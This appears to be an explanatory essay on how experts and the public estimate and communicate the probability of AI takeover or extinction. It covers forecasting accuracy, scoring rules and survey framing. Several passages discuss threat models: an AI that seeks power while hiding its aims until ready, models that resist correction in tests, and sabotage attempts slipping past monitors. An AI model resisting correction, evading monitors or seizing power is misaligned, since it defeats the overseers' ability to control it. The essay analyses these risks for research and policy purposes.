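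Experts who knew more about AI safety concepts were slightly more worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreement that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Of those familiar with the idea, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that misbehave, compared with 41% of the rest.

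Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. On this account, researchers who haven't encountered the argument that AI systems might seek power think of AI as a tool, and would worry more if they read about it. The numbers fit the opposite explanation just as well, that people who are already worried read about AI safety, while people who find the idea silly have no reason to learn its vocabulary. The link between scepticism and unfamiliarity therefore doesn't show that reading the research would make sceptics more worried.

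Both could be true, and the way Field recruited participants may have strengthened the association. In a sample of 111, even ten very worried safety researchers who know the terms make a difference. With a response rate of about 10%, self-selection could have distorted the sample in other ways. The worried experts knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

The best way to separate the two explanations is to teach a randomly chosen group of experts about AI safety and see whether they become more worried. Field did a small version of this by giving participants one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data were too weak to show that the warnings had caused it. That counts a little against the idea that ignorance is the main cause, although the reading took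 only a few minutes. Sceptics in the 2022 tournament were exposed to the arguments for months and barely changed their estimates. Among the thousands of researchers in the 2023 survey, those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave risk estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't, so any link between studying the subject and fearing it seems modest.

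## Can a probability for an unprecedented event be tested?

Experts who disagree about the chance of AI takeover have no records to consult, because no AI takeover has happened. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts them with John Graunt, a merchant who used London's parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Anyone who doubted his figure could check it against the same records.

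Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, tests predictions by tying them to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) calls this method "not wholly satisfactory" for a prediction that everyone will die.

Betting doesn't help much either, because nobody can collect on a bet after extinction. A pessimist could take the money now and repay it later if humanity survives. Someone who would normally promise at most $148 in ten years for $100 today should promise up to 148 / 0.9 ≈ $164 if they see a 10% chance of extinction by then. But this only raises the interest rate from 4% to about 5.1% a year, and plenty of people pay more than that for reasons unrelated to extinction.

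### Calibration and scoring rules

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they said 30%. Calibration has to be judged on all of a person's forecasts. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, built a reputation by heavily advertising his successful ones.

The most common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

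Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The score measures more than calibration. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones, and scores 0.21. One who correctly says 80% on a third of the days and 5% on the rest is also perfectly calibrated, and gets a better score of about 0.085.

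The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If someone believes the chance is b but reports r, their expected score is

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = (r − b)² + b(1 − b).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the best choice is r = b. Some sensible-looking rules don't have this property. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, a person who believed 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% but only 0.30 for reporting 0%.

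### How much do quiet years tell us?

Scoring rules need many forecasts to work on, and takeover by a given date is only one event. Still, each year without a takeover is some evidence. Suppose Priya gives takeover a 10% chance per decade and Tom gives it 1%, both with a constant hazard rate. The chance of five quiet years is 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.949 for Priya and 0.99^0.5 ≈ 0.995 for Tom. Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if Priya is right than if Tom is:

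0.949 / 0.995 ≈ 0.95.

A listener who initially thought Priya and Tom were equally likely to be right should now lower Priya's chance from 50% to 48.8%. The ratio would take more than 300 quiet years to fall to 1 in 20. If both of them expect no danger until AI is much more capable, quiet years before then have a ratio of exactly 1 and are not evidence for either view.

A takeover within the five years would be much stronger evidence, favouring Priya by about ten to one, but that evidence would come too late to use.

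### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, another computer scientist, think governments should ignore these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they ask how a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic. Since there are no past takeovers to study, people have suggested comparisons with extinct animals and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids without having seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers", since forecasters have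 only personal judgement to rely on.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions can't show whether they exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% confident that the first would have the better Brier score.

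That figure is less damning than it looks, because it is large mostly due to luck in which events happen, which hides the tiny difference between the two forecasters. If both answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out and roughly 80,000 questions would be enough. Testing people only on rare events would take even fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, they are probably exaggerating, because the chance of that would be only 0.99^300, or about 5%, if they were right. But skill at forecasting plane crashes and bank failures might not carry over to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this objection, which is much stronger than the one about the number of questions.

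They also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, so a forecaster who is unsure may prefer a higher number. Consider someone who is 90% confident that the risk is 0.1% and 10% confident that it's 50%. Under a proper scoring rule, their best answer is the average:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.09%.

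Narayanan and Kapoor say that the median, here 0.1%, may be closer to what people mean by a true belief. But the average is the right number for deciding what to do about a disaster that can happen only once, and it isn't an exaggeration.

Part of their case is the political argument that a liberal government owes people a justification when it limits their freedom, for instance by restricting the open release of AI models, and that a guess is not a justification. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and set aside the reasons forecasters might be underestimating the risk. They want governments to adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

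A reader commented that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but it's hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

An essay from the Cosmos Institute objects that no outcome could show a p(doom) to be wrong. An estimate of 30%, for example, is compatible both with AI going well and with AI killing everyone. The essay concludes that the number describes the speaker's state of mind and not the world. It draws on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. It also cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that the probability of a one-off event depends on how one classifies it. AI-caused extinction could be classified as a new technology going wrong or as a catastrophe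 befalling a species, and the two classifications suggest different probabilities.

No single outcome could refute a p(doom) estimate, but the same is true of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. The Cosmos Institute answers that a weather forecaster makes hundreds of similar forecasts, so people can check the forecaster's record even if they can't check tomorrow's number. That difference leaves p(doom) untested, but it doesn't make it meaningless. People also usually base their p(doom) on other beliefs, such as whether safety training will keep working on more capable AI, and researchers can test some of those. The Cosmos Institute wants more of that research, but it objects to compressing the results into "15% chance of extinction" when no model connects them to that number.

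### Deciding without a reliable number

Gary Marcus had already answered a simpler version of this argument in *p(doom)* (2023): "Just because we can't estimate something well doesn't mean it can't kill us." He gave synthetic biology as another danger that deserves precautions even though nobody can calculate the risk. He wasn't defending high estimates, and in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he dismissed the idea of extinction by 2030 but insisted that AI poses many other real risks.

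Marcus quoted Aryeh Englander, a graduate student writing a dissertation on such estimates, who suggested starting from the decision. Imagine a precaution that costs $1 billion and would halve the chance p of a disaster costing $1 trillion. In billions of dollars, it is worth buying if

p × 0.5 × 1,000 > 1, or p > 0.2%.

A government that puts p between 1% and 20% should buy the precaution, wherever in that range the true value lies. If its range is 0.01% to 10%, the range alone doesn't determine whether to buy it, and more research could be worthwhile. A government that does nothing because it has no reliable number is acting as if p were below 0.2%, unless it doubts that the precaution would work or objects to it for another reason, such as the one about freedom.

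*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, similarly argues that when they call a risk "negligible" they are also estimating it, only less clearly. The reply cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a case where numbers helped. Between December 2021 and February 2022, commentators were still publishing confident articles about why Russia would not invade, while the Metaculus community's estimate rose from 34% to 45% and then to 70% about two weeks before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that invasions, unlike an AI takeover, have many precedents.

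A decision-maker may need to know how much an action would reduce the risk, rather than how large the risk is. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, is very unsure how likely extinction is, but reasons that if mathematicians can reduce the probability by 0.1%, they will save more than eight million lives in expectation. His calculation uses only the size of the reduction, which is at least as hard to estimate as the probability of extinction itself.

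Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They write that a 20% forecast is little help in judging whether a given policy would change that probability, and they recommend asking how the forecast differs under different policies. They also recommend that governments treat forecasts of AGI as scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

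The critics have since moved towards such planning. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), which Kapoor and others wrote with people behind the AI 2027 scenario, accepts that alignment is unsolved and that safety can't depend on training alone. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI transformative and announced regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning of AI that improves itself. In the first tests, AI couldn't do such research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. The three also want society's resilience to AI's harms to become central. They can hold these positions without accepting anyone's p(doom), and people with very different estimates could support much of what they propose.

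### Accuracy on nearer questions

Nobody can score forecasts of takeover, so the obvious substitute is to check who has been right about AI so far. This can be done with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, because its experts and superforecasters also answered questions with early deadlines. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes on four measures of AI progress, and experts had given 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

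Multiplied together, the ratios for all four measures imply that the results were about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That overstates the evidence, because the measures are closely related and anyone who expected slow progress would be wrong about all of them. But the Olympiad result alone gives a ratio of almost 4, which is far more informative than five quiet years.

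The experts did worse on carbon capture. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

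Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

AI has continued to outpace most forecasts. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concluded that superforecasters had again underestimated progress the most, while experts were closer and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that experts mostly expected much slower progress than those leaders, who were warning that superintelligence was imminent.

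People who expect rapid progress have predicted AI benchmark results well. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions for 2025. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that such AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes above 10%.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
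| Fixing real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

They were less successful with the questions closest to catastrophe, about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The Brier score is

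(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26,

which is slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Three related questions can't show much about anyone's skill, but they do show that good benchmark forecasts don't guarantee good forecasts of danger.

### Does this accuracy carry over to catastrophe?

An AI takeover requires two steps: someone builds AI capable of taking over, and that AI then does so. Benchmarks are mostly evidence about the first step. Suppose two people both give such AI an 80% chance of existing by 2040, but one gives it a 1% chance of then taking over and the other gives it 50%. Their overall probabilities of takeover are 0.8% and 40%, yet they will make the same predictions about benchmarks and get the same scores for accuracy.

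The record does count against estimates that are low only because the forecaster expected slow progress. A superforecaster who put the probability of human extinction from AI at 0.38% in 2022, mainly because AGI seemed a century away, should probably give a higher number now. A forecaster who expected AGI soon but thought people would keep it under control doesn't have that reason to change their estimate.

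Smaller disasters might be a better guide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which AI models forecast harms from AI. Harford reports that these harms range from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity, and that people can observe the smaller losses. The models estimate the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

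AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says the remaining problem is to learn how that success declines on other kinds of question. Questions about extinction are among the least like ordinary ones.

Using small disasters to estimate the probability of large ones works for asteroids because the same physics governs both. It should work for AI too if large disasters are bigger versions of small ones, such as a software failure that spreads further. A deliberate takeover may be different, because an AI system that wanted power and understood its situation might cause no small disasters until it was ready.

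### Evidence that should change an estimate

Researchers can get more direct evidence about control by testing whether models resist correction, whether bad behaviour learned on one task spreads to others, and whether models that pass safety tests behave differently once conditions change. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk, and collected 75 such questions.

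People can draw different conclusions from the same test result. Suppose Nadia and Oscar both give a 10% chance to the claim that AI built with today's methods will seize power if it can. Then a model resists correction in a test. Nadia had given this a 90% chance if the claim was true and 30% if it was false, a likelihood ratio of 3. Her odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, so her probability rises to 25%. Oscar thinks testers can provoke almost any model into misbehaving, so he had given resistance a 90% chance if the claim was true and 80% if it was false. His probability rises only to about 11%.

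Both did the arithmetic correctly. But to be consistent, Nadia must be more reassured than Oscar if the model accepts correction. Her estimate should fall to 1.6%, and his to 5.3%. If she would find some reason to stay at 10%, her rise to 25% wasn't justified either. Writing down the likelihoods before the test makes such one-sided reasoning easier to catch.

A person's initial estimate of a risk also limits how much a later event can consistently raise it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* describes someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, this person raises their estimate to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because the possibility of the attack alone would contribute 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the initial estimate, which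 is ten times its stated total. The estimate could rise to one in 10,000 at most. Someone who would raise it to one in a thousand should have started at one in 100,000 or higher.

People can also interpret tests of oversight differently. Suppose a company has a model attempt 100 acts of sabotage and its monitors catch 98. This will reassure someone who worries about frequent small failures, but someone who worries about one well-planned attempt will ask about the two that the monitors missed, and whether a more capable model would try something nobody thought to test.

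Sarma and colleagues describe a similar problem with the share of AI research that AI does itself. A rapid rise in that share could mean that progress is about to accelerate, or that companies need the automation just to keep up their current pace. Tracking the pace of progress as well as the share would help tell these apart. But much of the data is private, and if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, governments may have to make their most important decisions before they know which explanation is right.

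## How do listeners understand the numbers?

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction reached millions of people, most of whom had probably never seen anyone put a number on it. Axios explained that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside the labs heard a safety alarm.

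In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), who builds AI infrastructure, thinks most non-technical people who hear "10%" from a head of alignment science assume it's an expert estimate backed by evidence, when it's really a subjective probability. Gold offers no survey of listeners to support this, but it's plausible, because an epidemiologist's percentage usually does rest on data from earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. Gold wants AI researchers to keep warning people but stop giving numbers.

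The listeners were partly right, though. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans, so anyone who read the post as an alarm understood it as intended. If they misunderstood something, it was probably the kind of evidence behind the 10%.

### The aircraft comparison

Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. At the end of November, the newsletter *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* (BrooklynDad_Defiant!, 2026) still posed much the same question.

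The comparison with flying is right about what a risk of that size would justify. Passengers who believe they have a 10% chance of dying should refuse to fly, whether the 10% comes from crash records or an engineer's honest judgement. The comparison is also right about the burden of proof, because a manufacturer has to show that a new design is safe before an airline can carry passengers in it.

The comparison with an aircraft fails because the two figures rest on different kinds of evidence. An aircraft's failure rate comes from tests and records, so a 10% figure from Boeing would suggest that somebody had found a serious fault or counted many failures. Hubinger's figure is a judgement, mostly about systems that nobody has built yet.

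This affects how much the number is likely to move. Suppose a researcher is 80% sure that advanced AI will turn out to be easy to control, and otherwise sees a 50% chance of extinction. The researcher's overall estimate is

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10,

or 10%, but they expect to change it to either about 0% or about 50% once they know more. An airline that had measured a 10% crash rate over thousands of flights would expect the next thousand to give about 10% again.

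The newsletter's version also applies Hubinger's estimate for a whole decade to each flight. If every flight had a 10% chance of crashing, fewer than half of passengers would survive seven flights (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). Axios avoids this problem by talking about a generation of aircraft. Both versions leave out a passenger's ability to choose not to fly. Nobody can opt out of an AI takeover alone, so companies and governments decide whether to take the risk.

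### What is it 30% of?

Even familiar probabilities confuse people. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of 750 people in five cities about what that forecast means. Each person chose the best and worst of three interpretations: rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow.

When meteorologists forecast a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, they mean that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of people surveyed in New York chose this meaning, but only between a fifth and a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. In all four European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain 30% of the time tomorrow. One person in Milan called the idea of a percentage of days "most absurd". Several people in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that three out of ten meteorologists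 expected rain. People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives did only slightly better (a correlation of 0.2).

Someone who takes "a 30% chance of rain" to mean that it will rain 30% of the time has mistaken a possibility for a certainty. Listeners could similarly take "a 20% chance of AI takeover" to mean that a takeover is already a fifth complete, or that 20% of researchers expect one. This is a guess, since Gigerenzer and colleagues asked only about rain. The mistake may also matter less than it seems. On average, people who understood the forecast said they would take an umbrella once the chance of rain reached 56%, while those who thought the percentage referred to how much of the region would get rain said 51%.

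Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend naming the reference class, the set of cases a percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that an antidepressant gave them a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist later switched to saying that three to five of every ten patients have such problems, and patients seemed less anxious.

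A doctor can explain a risk by saying how many patients out of ten it affects, but AI takeover has no similar group of cases to count. The nearest substitute is the way a young woman in Athens explained a 30% chance of rain. She said that if we had 100 lives, it would rain tomorrow in 30 of them. This makes clear that the event may not happen at all, but nobody can count how many of those lives would include it.

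People who understand which event a percentage refers to may still disagree about whether 10% is a lot. In *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, interviewers showed members of the public their own risk of breast or colon cancer over the next ten years and asked what risk they would count as high. Answers ranged from 0.5% to 60%. The most common answer was 10%, but only seven people gave it. Over half were unclear about why they had chosen their number.

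### Would words be clearer?

Gold advises leaving out the number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has long tried this in its reports, using words with fixed meanings instead. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community interpreted the IPCC's probability phrases. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability each phrase was meant to convey. One group saw only the words. Another could look up the IPCC's definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range next to each phrase, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

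| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When a sentence gave no numbers, the median reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Letting people look up the definitions helped a little. Printing the numerical range in the sentence helped more, reducing the share of interpretations that fell outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%.

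If a researcher replaced "less than 10%" with "very unlikely", half the audience could think the chance was one in three or more. The severity of an event also affects how people interpret such phrases, so they might read "very unlikely" differently for extinction than for heat waves.

Budescu and others later repeated the test around the world, collecting almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Only 27% of people read them as the IPCC does, rising to 40% when they also saw the numbers, according to *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, from the news organisation FERN. Budescu also redefined the phrases to match how Americans already use them. In the British and Australian samples, this raised agreement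 from 26% to about 40% without any numbers in the text.

Budescu recommends giving words and numbers together. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people in which this worked better than words alone, but no better than numbers alone. Experiments of this kind measure whether the listener ends up with the probability the speaker intended. Gold's main worry is whether the listener knows if that probability came from a thousand test flights or from one person's judgement, which these experiments don't measure.

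### When "50%" means "I don't know"

Numbers can also mislead researchers who ask the public for them. In several surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, suspiciously many people answered 50%. In two studies, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999, *Fifty-fifty=50%?*) found an excess of 50s when people had to supply a number themselves, but not when they chose from a scale with the options written out. Some people apparently use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea.

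Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then whether each answer was a good estimate or they didn't really know. People who had said 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know. The estimates people marked as "don't know" also matched their ages and illnesses less closely, as one would expect if those estimates carried little information.

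Answers other than 50% can also be uninformative. *What can we learn from the fifties?* analysed what Americans expected from the stock market between 1999 and 2001. At least 65% of the 50% answers conveyed no information, but other numbers made up at least 30% of the uninformative answers. So the AI researcher whose "10%" stands for enormous uncertainty is not unusual. If that researcher talks to someone who would express the same uncertainty as "fifty-fifty", the two will seem to disagree by 40 percentage points.

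### How the question changes the answer

The public's estimates of AI extinction risk depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. In early 2023 the polling company YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction, with no time limit, and 44% said "very" or "somewhat" likely. That April Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults a similar question but added time limits. After weighting the answers to represent the country, it estimated that 22% of adults thought extinction from AI at least "moderately likely" within 50 years, and 9% within 10 years.

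Some YouGov respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future. But the deadline may not explain the whole gap, because the answer options also differed, and a person might call the same risk "somewhat likely" but not "moderately likely". When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. A newspaper could accurately have reported either that nearly half of Americans thought AI was likely to end humanity or that one in 25 thought it was the most likely cause of extinction.

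Asking for odds instead of a percentage can have a much larger effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of college graduates, mentioned earlier for its "1 in X" question, the median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2% when people gave percentages and 1 in 30 million when they gave odds, a difference of 600,000 times. (The medians given earlier, 5% and 1 in 15 million, are for extinction from any cause.)

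It is unclear which answer is closer to what people believe. Those who answered in odds saw examples of rare events, which may have lowered their answers. A percentage box may raise answers, because people seldom enter anything below 1%. Showing the same examples as percentages would help separate the two effects. An institute employee commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* said the size of the difference had surprised the team, but thought the tournament's forecasters were probably less affected than the public.

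Experts' answers also depend on how a question is framed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI researchers for the year by which AI had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reaching a given ability. It asked others for the chance that AI would do so within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both questions ask how the probability rises over time, but they produced different forecasts for every ability in the survey. The final results averaged the two sets of forecasts.

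The format of a number also changes how large a risk feels. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, 2,500 people rated five risks of dying from an infection on a scale from "very low" to "very high". At every level of risk, the ratings differed depending on whether people saw a percentage or a frequency such as "1 in 20", and the difference was greatest for a risk of 5%.

### An experiment at a public lecture

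On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

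About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. In the main question, people estimated the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". They chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoint of each range. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. A median can rise this much when very few people change their answers. If five people answer 30%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 70%, and the person who answered 50% switches to 70%, the median rises by 20 points but the mean by only four.

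Among those who did move, 29 went up and 6 went down, which is too lopsided to be chance. People who had known little about the subject moved the most:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | No change | Went down | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
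| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject before. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so the result for experts is weak evidence. But the general pattern makes sense, because people who already know the arguments learn less from hearing them again. It also fits the 2022 forecasting tournament, where months of debate changed few minds.

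The newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. But an hour with one side's best-known advocate could make people more confident whether or not he was right, so the increase doesn't show that their new beliefs were more accurate.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their starting median of 50% is therefore weak evidence of what the public thinks. It may also be weak evidence of what the audience thought, because the middle option was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which would appeal to anyone who had no idea.

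The survey also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they thought the speaker or their neighbours would approve, although their answers were anonymous. Others may have reconsidered because they were answering the same question twice. Asking a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half afterwards would have removed the second problem. Isolating the effect of the arguments would also require surveying a similar audience at a different lecture. A survey some weeks later would show whether the change lasted. Because Soares gave the talk and Kestin moderated it, an independent repeat would be especially useful.

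The wording matters just as much. The 70% applies to a world in which nobody interferes much with AI companies. Someone who gives that world a 50% chance, and sees a 10% risk if governments do step in, should put the overall risk at

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40,

or 40%. The question that AI Impacts put to AI researchers in 2023, when their median was 5%, had no such condition. Comparing the 70% with the 5% would make the audience look more alarmed relative to the experts than it was, even apart from the different people, dates and answer options.

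### What a clear statement would contain

A clear statement of AI risk would name the outcome and the period. It would also give the conditions, a range and the basis for the estimate. For example, a researcher might say:

"I think there is a 5% to 20% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2036, if companies keep improving it at the present rate and governments don't intervene. That is my own judgement, based mainly on how current models behave in tests. There are no past cases to calculate it from, and some of my colleagues would say less than 1%."

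Much of this follows the advice Budescu and colleagues gave the IPCC. They recommend defining the event precisely, since people may disagree about a forecast only because they picture different events. They also recommend explaining where the uncertainty comes from and using a narrower range when the evidence is better. In their experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower estimates.

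A range also helps listeners judge how much the uncertainty matters. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who worked on the 2022 tournament, explains that the ratio between two estimates matters when people multiply a probability by the harm a disaster would cause. Going from 5% to 20% and going from 50% to 65% are both increases of 15 percentage points, but the first quadruples the expected harm, while the second raises it by less than a third. The difference in percentage points matters more to someone who wants to keep the risk below a fixed limit, such as 5%.

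The basis for a number is probably the hardest part to explain, and the part most listeners need. Hubinger's number came with no explanation of how he reached it. Adding a few words such as "this is my judgement, and nobody has measured it" would address Gold's complaint directly.

Reporters may still leave out the time period. Hubinger had put ">10%" right next to "within the next decade", but the headline and summary of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave no period. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combined Hubinger's number with a deadline from Coxon, who had written that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The headline also credited the estimate to Coxon. If Hubinger's 10% is spread evenly over ten years, the chance by the end of 2030 is about 4.4%, less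 than half the headline's figure.

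## How much should a speaker's interests count against a warning?

Even when a researcher states an estimate clearly, listeners have to decide how much to trust the researcher. Hubinger, for example, works for a company that may gain or lose from what he says. Psychologists study this problem as source credibility, which a Macmillan textbook defines as how expert and trustworthy an audience considers a speaker to be.

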